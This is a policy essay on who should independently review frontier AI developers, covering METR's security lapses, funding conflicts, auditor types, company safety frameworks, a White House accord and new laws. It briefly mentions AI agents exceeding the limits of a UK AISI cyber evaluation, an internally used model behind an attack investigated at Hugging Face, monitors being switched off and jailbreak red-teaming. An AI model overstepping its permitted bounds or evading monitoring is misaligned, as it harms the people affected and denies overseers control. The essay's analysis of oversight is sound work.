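METR's two security incidents show how hard it is for a small organisation to protect secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal server and spent three weeks using model credits worth about $600,000. METR (2026) explains that it was slow to notice partly because it often runs very large experiments. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the unusual usage.

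In May, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to cover only public models but included some data from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid them a bounty. Attackers had probed the same service, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. It deserves credit for publishing all this, but developers would be right to consider both incidents when deciding what to share.

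Larger reviewers can leak information too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020.

### Where these qualities conflict

Having more clients makes a reviewer less dependent on each one, but it also increases the risk that one company's secrets will reach another. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the METR team partly because the same evaluators may work for other developers. The team also works separately from the rest of METR. Even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its material, so they can't check its work.

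Discretion can also conflict with openness. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. Staff may comment on AI companies only from public information, and should avoid blanket claims such as that no company is close to a certain ability. METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. Companies would probably share much less without rules like these. But under these rules, some of the best-informed outsiders can say very little in public except through an official report, which a company may be able to redact.

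The hardest conflict is between keeping a company's cooperation and criticising it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This worry affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

In its earlier study of AI agents at four companies, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though an editor might have cut those anyway. Because any withdrawal would have been silent, readers could not have distinguished a company that refused to take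 part from one that withdrew because it disliked where the study was heading.

### How the candidates compare

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Candidate | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Protecting secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
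| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The accounting firms have the most high scores, but they know little about the most advanced AI. They might also decide the market is too small to justify risking their reputations. AI audit firms usually check products that other businesses build on AI models, such as hiring tools, so they rarely have to protect anything as valuable as a leading model's weights. Security firms are good at finding technical weaknesses but have less experience assessing how a company makes decisions.

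Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff and gathering evidence. In many places, legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure in court. This protection could encourage a company to look for problems it would otherwise avoid writing down, but it could also help the company keep what it finds from the public.

The table has no column for independence, although Homewood and colleagues discuss conflicts of interest elsewhere. An accounting firm that hopes to sell tax advice to a developer would therefore get the same scores as one that has promised never to.

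Some of the 2025 ratings already look out of date. Evaluation organisations scored low on compliance reviews because they had never done one. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR told readers not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had done that work under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, questioned staff at two developers and tested whether OpenAI's records of an attack were complete. None of this was a compliance review, but the skills overlap considerably, so "low" now seems too harsh. On protecting secrets, METR's recent incidents give no reason to rate it above "medium".

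The low score for consulting firms' AI expertise also fits Accenture less well now that its specialist business, Faculty, is testing Anthropic's safeguards. But Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help Accenture's clients use Claude. It therefore has more to lose from a damaging report than the review fee.

Homewood and colleagues' ratings leave out government institutes, academics and researchers working alone. Government institutes don't need a developer's money and can handle classified information, and UK AISI has an excellent record of breaking safeguards. But these institutes usually need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may not want to embarrass them. They can also make mistakes, as UK AISI did in July when agents went beyond the limits of its cyber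 evaluation.

Academics usually have strong methods and a professional reason to publish. They may also be slow, and few university departments could protect an unreleased model from a determined thief. An unaffiliated researcher can be blunt because they have no contract to lose, but they can see only what the company makes public.

### Why mixed teams blur responsibility

No candidate scores high on everything, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. They would pair an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation for a more ambitious review, and with experts in particular risks for a comprehensive one. The company could hire each firm separately, a consortium, or one firm that subcontracts to the others.

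A mixed team can still miss a problem that falls between its members' responsibilities. An accounting firm might confirm that a company has a procedure for monitoring its AI agents, while an evaluation organisation attacks the monitor and finds it strong. If staff switch the monitor off for certain experiments, both could report accurately on their own part without discovering this, and each could reasonably claim afterwards that the other should have asked.

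Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because research on financial audits found that signatures improved results. Assigning responsibility for the whole audit is easier with subcontracting than with separate contracts, because one firm then has the authority to ask questions across the whole company and can't shift the blame to another firm.

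But an accountant who leads the team may be signing technical conclusions they cannot judge. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the accountant might also be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Letting the technical partner publish a dissent would probably help, because the lead auditor could not then quietly soften a finding.

Subcontracting could also let people who recently left a developer contribute without putting them in charge. For example, a former engineer could explain how the training system works but have no say in the verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting as an alternative to a long ban on recent employees, which could leave too few qualified people.

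### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay its reviewer. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor at Brown University, told CNBC that the question is whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, CNBC, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva).

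The pressure to be lenient is stronger for a small firm, because one large client may provide most of its income. Firms have some reason to be honest, since companies hire well-known auditors partly for their reputations. But a lenient review may not damage a firm's reputation until something goes wrong, whereas losing a contract reduces its income immediately.

METR doesn't charge fees. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are less tempting than cash. They also allow investigations that a nonprofit might struggle to afford. But they create some dependence, because METR uses free tokens from developers for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company cut off the supply after a critical report, unrelated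 work would suffer. A company could reduce this worry by promising credits for a fixed period, whatever the reviewer finds.

Donations from developers' staff raise a similar problem. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes appears to have allowed such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of leading AI companies, including gifts others make at their direction. The stricter rule seems right, because many of these employees own shares in the company METR is assessing, and nearly half of a nonprofit's budget is far more than the 10% or 15% that other professions allow from one client.

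That leaves philanthropy as METR's main source of money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR clearly doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. Its named donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. METR also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

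Philanthropic money can also have links to AI companies. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that some of METR's funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass argued that the money passes through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz said that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's public list of funders includes neither organisation, but the list is incomplete.

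Even if Bass were right about where the money came from, that would not show that the money changed a finding. METR's most critical published review was of an Anthropic report. But a conflict of interest can matter without dishonesty, and readers cannot judge an indirect link they don't know about. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Reviewers that depend on donations could add their large donors' holdings in AI companies to these registers, where they know them.

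### Lessons from Enron and Wirecard

Supporters of AI auditing often point to financial auditing, where outsiders have checked companies' confidential records for decades, though it has also had some major failures.

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the company and about $27 million for other services. A tough audit would have put both sums at risk. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. An AI company that adopted the same principle would not use its safety reviewer as a consultant or business partner.

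Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in its bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade, and for several years had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm large balances instead of asking the bank directly. Reviewers of AI developers also need evidence from someone other than the company under review, but this is much harder to get than in finance. METR checked whether its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were complete by comparing them with messages from the agents' board, but OpenAI had supplied both. A cloud provider might be able to confirm how much computing power a developer had used, but no outside party comparable to a bank holds an independent copy of a developer's safety records.

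The comparison with finance is weaker in other ways. Accountants have detailed standards and can usually establish whether a sum of money exists, while AI reviewers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. The Big Four also have thousands of clients, which in 2017 included every company in the S&P 500, so each firm could withstand losing one. Still, the incentives are similar enough that reformers have borrowed several remedies from finance.

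A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and its reviewer, in either direction. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, for instance, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. The rule takes little effort to apply and weakens the temptation to please a future employer. In AI, a long wait could exclude many of the few people who understand the work, and an experienced researcher's knowledge of a fast-moving developer might be out of date by the time the wait ended.

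With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund pays the reviewers. No developer can then punish a critical reviewer by withholding a fee. But a developer that chooses its own reviewer can still pick a different one next year, so pooled fees work best when someone else assigns the reviewers.

The best evidence for combining the two remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported pollution much more accurately than auditors whom factories chose and paid as usual, and the factories they audited also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show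 how much each remedy contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk that a model will deceive its developer. Still, the experiment suggests that who picks and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

Assigning reviewers at random would be awkward while only a handful of organisations can do the work, since a biosecurity group can't replace a team that investigates computer networks. Perhaps the best option for now is a pooled fund with a short list of qualified reviewers for each kind of task. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to having the audited company pay, but under Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the audited company still pays.

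### A few insiders, the government or a crowd

Anthropic defends its embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer. It accepts that the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot decline its examiners.

The case for giving a few vetted reviewers deep access is still strong. Someone has to read the documents and run the unreleased models, and each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak. METR could not have learned from public information that Anthropic thought its models might have doubled the pace of research.

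NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, so an organisation can start with a narrow investigation and earn more trust. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. This is a sensible way to build a larger pool of reviewers, but an evaluator who wants to move up a tier may hesitate to criticise the company that makes the decision. A small group of insiders can also come to share the same assumptions, and there may be nobody else in a position to notice what they miss.

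Government testers could bring knowledge that no private reviewer has. Intelligence agencies may know which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build, or hold information about unpublished software flaws that a nonprofit would have to buy. Testers with that knowledge can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, without revealing anything dangerous to the developer or the public. But if a government institute reports that a safeguard is adequate and its reasons are classified, outside scientists cannot check the verdict and may have to take it on trust. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and secrecy makes either kind hard to detect.

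The opposite approach is to let many researchers test the products that anyone can use. Suppose 200 researchers each have a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their efforts are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice many will try similar ideas, so the true figure would be lower. This approach also can't find flaws in a model that only employees can use.

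Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour may break a company's terms of use, and could lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour is a promise to protect them if they act in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues thought the protection's scope was still ambiguous.

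*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and a system for sharing them with every developer that might be affected. A jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's, so a researcher who reports it only to the first company leaves the others exposed.

Developers already invite some of this work through bug bounties, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, but the company chooses the target and decides which reports count. A safe harbour would also protect researchers who want to study problems the company had not thought of or would rather not discuss.

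The main objection to protecting researchers is that a criminal could claim to be one. A company can't easily tell the two apart by their prompts, since both may ask for the same forbidden information. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to be targeted and to depend on researchers following established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm that the research causes. For most topics, it may be enough to require researchers to report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it. For biological weapons, where a successful test could produce dangerous information, it would be safer to protect only researchers who have registered beforehand.

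The Wirecard case is a good reason not to rely on insiders alone. Journalists at the Financial Times and investors betting against the company raised doubts for years while its auditor, EY, which had far better access, approved the accounts. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. A safe harbour would give outside critics of AI developers some protection against similar legal action.

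### Which task suits which candidate

An accounting firm should probably lead a compliance review, because most of the work is sampling records, testing controls and interviewing staff. It would need an evaluation organisation to assess the technical evidence, and it should not sell the developer anything else. A law firm could usefully interpret disputed promises, such as OpenAI's clause about long-range autonomy, if the developer agrees in advance to publish the firm's interpretation.

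Evaluation organisations are the strongest candidates for reviewing risk reports, testing unreleased models and investigating agents that misbehave. These tasks need people who understand how models fail and can work inside the company for weeks. METR has the most published experience of this work. That is a reason to use it, but also to fund competitors, because if one organisation reviews every developer, any mistake in its methods will affect all of the reviews.

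Security firms should check how well a developer protects its model weights. They could also check how well test environments are isolated, including those that outside evaluators run, since a faulty connection caused several of the 2026 incidents.

Government institutes are best placed to test safeguards against biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, because the most useful information may be classified. Private specialists should attack the same safeguards, since they can bring different ideas and may be freer to publish. Once a product is public, a large group of researchers with a safe harbour can keep looking for flaws long after the official testers have finished.

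Academics are particularly well suited to checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and they can often do this without secret material. A good survey researcher, for example, could have improved Anthropic's staff survey.

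## Who chooses the reviewers, and what follows from a bad finding

Even a well-qualified reviewer has little effect if the company can hire a more lenient one next year or release the model despite the findings. Whether the company can do either depends on who appoints the reviewer and what rules apply after a bad finding.

### Three ways to choose a reviewer

A developer can choose its own reviewer, as Anthropic did with METR. An accrediting body can decide who is qualified and let the developer pick from its list. A government can assign the reviewer or do the review itself.

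| | Developer chooses | Accrediting body approves | Government assigns or does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The developer, by contract | The body sets a minimum, and the developer can add to it | The government, within its legal powers |
| Who reads the full report? | Whoever the contract names, usually executives and sometimes the board | Executives and the board, plus the body if it inspects the reviewer's work | The government, and usually the developer |
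| What does the public see? | Whatever the contract allows | A report with standard contents, if the rules require publication | Whatever the government releases, probably without classified details |
| Can a bad finding stop a release? | Only if the developer agrees | Not by itself, though a customer, insurer or court may act on it | Only if a law gives the government that power |

A company that chooses from a list can still shop for a friendly reviewer. Suppose a safety argument is borderline, and each of five honest reviewers has an independent 30% chance of accepting it. A company that approaches all five has about an 83% chance of finding at least one who accepts it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. Making companies disclose every reviewer they approached would probably help too.

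Government involvement doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had enough staff for four evaluations a quarter and companies released ten models in that time, six would go out without a finished evaluation.

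The Institute also thinks a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers. That seems plausible for testing models, but a government service would be open to political pressure. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration had nearly ruled out many safety reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience", and an administration with that view could assign reviewers who share it.

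### When Anthropic has to get a review

Anthropic's framework requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. For other reports, Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of seeking public outside review.

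Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets the first condition. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The condition is also met if AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's November estimate was close to that doubling, so a small change in the estimate could decide whether a review is compulsory. This hasn't mattered so far because Anthropic has invited METR anyway, but a company that wanted to avoid a review could take advantage of such a close call.

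The second condition is harder to avoid because any of four parties can declare a report significantly redacted: the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. Employees who have read the full version can also object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

Since Anthropic updated the framework on April 29, 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust, which is outside management, can therefore force a review even when the two conditions don't require one. But the review can be private, and the section on external review does not require Anthropic to tell the public about a private one.

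Under Anthropic's framework, a bad review would not stop a release, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later.

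Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised an earlier version of these rules for having no gate before release, and thought the outside reviews would come too late. He also asked who decides whether Anthropic has made the "strong argument" for safety that it recommends for the whole industry, a decision Anthropic currently makes itself. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees an advantage in risk reports that cannot block anything, because the people writing them have less reason to hide bad news. That is a real benefit only if someone acts on the bad news.

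Anthropic itself seems to regard this arrangement as second best. It says in its framework that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI's framework and the White House accord

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It sets a similar condition for having outsiders attack its safeguards. OpenAI therefore decides whether to have a review, who carries it out and what it covers. The embedded assessments it arranged in November go well beyond what the framework requires, but OpenAI could let those agreements lapse without breaking the framework.

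The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. None of these four measures requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

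The outside auditor's job is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is closer to a compliance review than an adequacy review. If a company intended a filter to catch only the crudest requests, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland notes that it has no legal weight. It also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company will hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before settling the standards to audit against. *White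 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The wording of each promise shows how much choice the company keeps.

| Promise | Operative words | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for a redacted report on a highly capable model | "we will complete a full external review process" | No, once both conditions hold |
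| Anthropic, for other risk reports | "work toward a practice" | Yes |
| Anthropic, at the Trust's request | "we will conduct a public or private external review" | No, but the Trust chooses whether to ask |
| OpenAI, for tests of a model's abilities | "when available and feasible" | Yes |
| Accord, outside auditor | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | No, but the accord has no legal force |
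| Accord, board review of compliance | "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" | Yes |

The administration may want more than this. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work.

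### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now mention outside assessors, but few of them make a developer hire one.

| Rule | Date | What it means for outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The AI Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement on August 2, 2026 | Companies that sign the safety chapter must use independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
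| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| California's SB 813 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditors |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration becomes compulsory on January 1, 2029 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence |

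The EU code is the most demanding of these. A company that signs its safety chapter must have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of evaluators, though a company could avoid outside evaluation by making only a half-hearted search.

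The company chooses these evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. Under the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the market. The EU therefore combines two of the three arrangements, since the company chooses the first reviewer and the government can add a second.

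Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says that proposals before California's SB 53 would have required third-party audits, and that the final law is narrower. A large developer has to describe any third-party evaluations when it releases a new model, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A developer that had no such evaluations could comply by saying so.

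SB 53 makes a compliance review more consequential, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A reviewer who finds that a developer didn't follow its framework may also have found a violation of the law. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic, to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act, had described its safety roadmap as a set of public goals rather than commitments.

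California's two newer laws regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires an AI company to get an audit. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer followed its framework, which SB 53 requires, but probably not trying to jailbreak a model.

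An auditor may not accept a covered audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, any fixes for the deficiencies it identifies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years.

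A company that gets an audit under SB 813 may also benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests this might make a court more lenient. But if the audit recorded a serious flaw that the company never fixed, it could also help the plaintiff.

California will require independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, but it will not require an audit to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the chatbot law the day after he signed the two auditing laws, as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes.

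On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to bring forward some of the auditing deadlines and to consult experts on stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists proposals to place state-approved auditors inside leading AI companies and to have auditors verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. It also mentions having third parties write the companies' safety plans. An organisation that writes a company's safety plan should not also audit it, because it would be checking its own work.

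### Four proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for evaluators to test against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give evaluators the deepest access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

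Anthropic circulated a fourth bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reports that under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The main difference between the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's bill is what happens when test results are inconclusive, as METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were. A regulator whose approval the developer needed could withhold it until someone ran better tests. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe with those results, and would probably lose. Requiring proof protects companies from an arbitrary regulator, but it works badly for dangers that are hard to measure.

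### Accreditation, and an auditor for the auditors

Accreditation means a trusted body checks whether a reviewer is competent and independent enough for a given kind of work. California's registry does only part of this. To register under AB 1405, an auditor must report its qualifications, services and procedures to the state, but does not have to pass a test of skill. The voluntary tier under SB 813 is closer to accreditation, because applicants must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing methods and metrics to measure them. The state must publish its criteria by May 1, 2027.

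Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. The endorsements seem important because a single certificate would not show whether a firm is good at red teaming, at checking an organisation, or at both.

Reviewers are accredited before they start work. To check the work itself, Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them authority, while the body could adapt as quickly as a private organisation. It could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for independent analysis of how good the audits are.

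The body would probably need to do more than inspect the paperwork of an AI audit. It could give red teams a test system with known weaknesses and count how many each team finds. It could then estimate how likely a team is to find a serious jailbreak, which readers need to know when the team reports finding none. For compliance reviewers, it could repeat a sample of the interviews and record checks.

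Strict accreditation would also have drawbacks. It could shut out new organisations when there are already too few, and the first standards would probably reflect the methods of whoever helped write them. Professional independence rules could rule out useful work, such as METR's early advice on OpenAI's open-weight experiments. Under a rule like California's, a reviewer who gave that advice might have to leave the later audit to someone else. That restriction seems worth accepting once there are enough reviewers to do both jobs.

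Accreditation also gives considerable power to whoever grants it. An administration that distrusts safety researchers could write criteria that few of them meet, and an industry-run body could favour reviewers whom companies like. Publishing the reasons for each rejection and allowing appeals would make either kind of abuse easier to see.

### What to delay

Homewood and colleagues consider three ways a company could respond when a reviewer finds that it has broken its framework. It could go ahead as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area.

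Suppose a reviewer finds two lapses three weeks before a release. The board committee never saw the red team's results, and staff failed to sort one batch of routine user feedback. If lapses never delay a release, the company releases the model on schedule and promises to fix both. If only lapses in key areas delay it, the company waits until the committee has read the results and made a decision, which might take a few days. If any lapse delays it, the company also waits for someone to sort the feedback, even though that has almost no bearing on whether the model is safe.

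Homewood and colleagues suggest no delay for a minimal review and delay in key areas for the two more demanding versions. They seem right not to suggest full delay, even for a comprehensive review. If every lapse stops a release, staff have a strong reason to hide small lapses, and a sympathetic reviewer may leave them out of the report. A full delay could also hold up an update that makes users safer.

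A company should list its key areas before the review starts, because otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss whatever went wrong as minor. The list should probably include the tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that a release depends on, the security of the model's weights, and the process for reporting bad results to people who can stop the release.

The delay also has to apply to the activity that the finding concerns. Holding back a public release does not reduce the risk from a model that employees already use, like the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. If a reviewer finds that monitoring does not cover some internal experiments, the company should pause those experiments. OpenAI took a similar step in August when it partially paused its Astra work, but it chose to do so without an outside finding that required it.

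Someone other than the company should confirm the repair before the delay ends. If OpenAI had needed UK AISI's confirmation before releasing GPT-5.5, it would have had a strong reason to send the institute a correctly configured version quickly.

Not every bad finding calls for a delay. When METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026 but not its evidence, the natural response was to improve the evidence. A finding that a model may be dangerous is more serious than a finding that the company filed a report late, and a rule that treats both as "noncompliance" will be too harsh on late reports or too lenient on dangerous models.

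### Whom to tell

Homewood and colleagues list several degrees of disclosure. A company could say nothing, acknowledge that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the steps it will take in response. It could also give different versions to different people.

| Version of the review | What the public gets | What key stakeholders get privately |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Only the fact that a review took place | Nothing more |
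| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary report |
| Comprehensive | A summary report | Detailed results |

Acknowledging a review without giving its result could be worse than saying nothing. A company that failed badly could still announce that independent experts had reviewed its safety practices, and most readers would assume it had passed.

Private disclosure can still be useful if it reaches people who can act on it, such as a board that can delay a release or a regulator that can investigate. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. Homewood and colleagues would also let employees read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. Employees can notice errors that a board would miss, as METR hoped when it asked Anthropic to show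 them its checklist answers.

The strongest reason to keep a finding private is that publishing it would help an attacker. If a red team finds a universal jailbreak, it should tell the developer first and publish a general account once the fix works. The agreement should set a deadline, because a company could otherwise keep the flaw secret by never fixing it. Security doesn't justify withholding a finding that a board committee failed to meet, because publishing it would embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker.

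The company should also have a chance to correct factual mistakes before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Reviewers can misread a log or misunderstand a conversation, and a false accusation could be damaging. But the company should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. If the two sides cannot agree, the report can include the company's reply.

Publicity may also reassure other developers, which a private report could not do. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies may feel less pressure to release untested models if they can see that their competitors follow their own safety frameworks.

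A report that a company calls private may not stay private. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which disclosed an investigation of AI companies on September 30, planned to demand information and executive testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. A government that can question the reviewer can learn what the review found without the developer's permission, and companies may respond by telling reviewers less.

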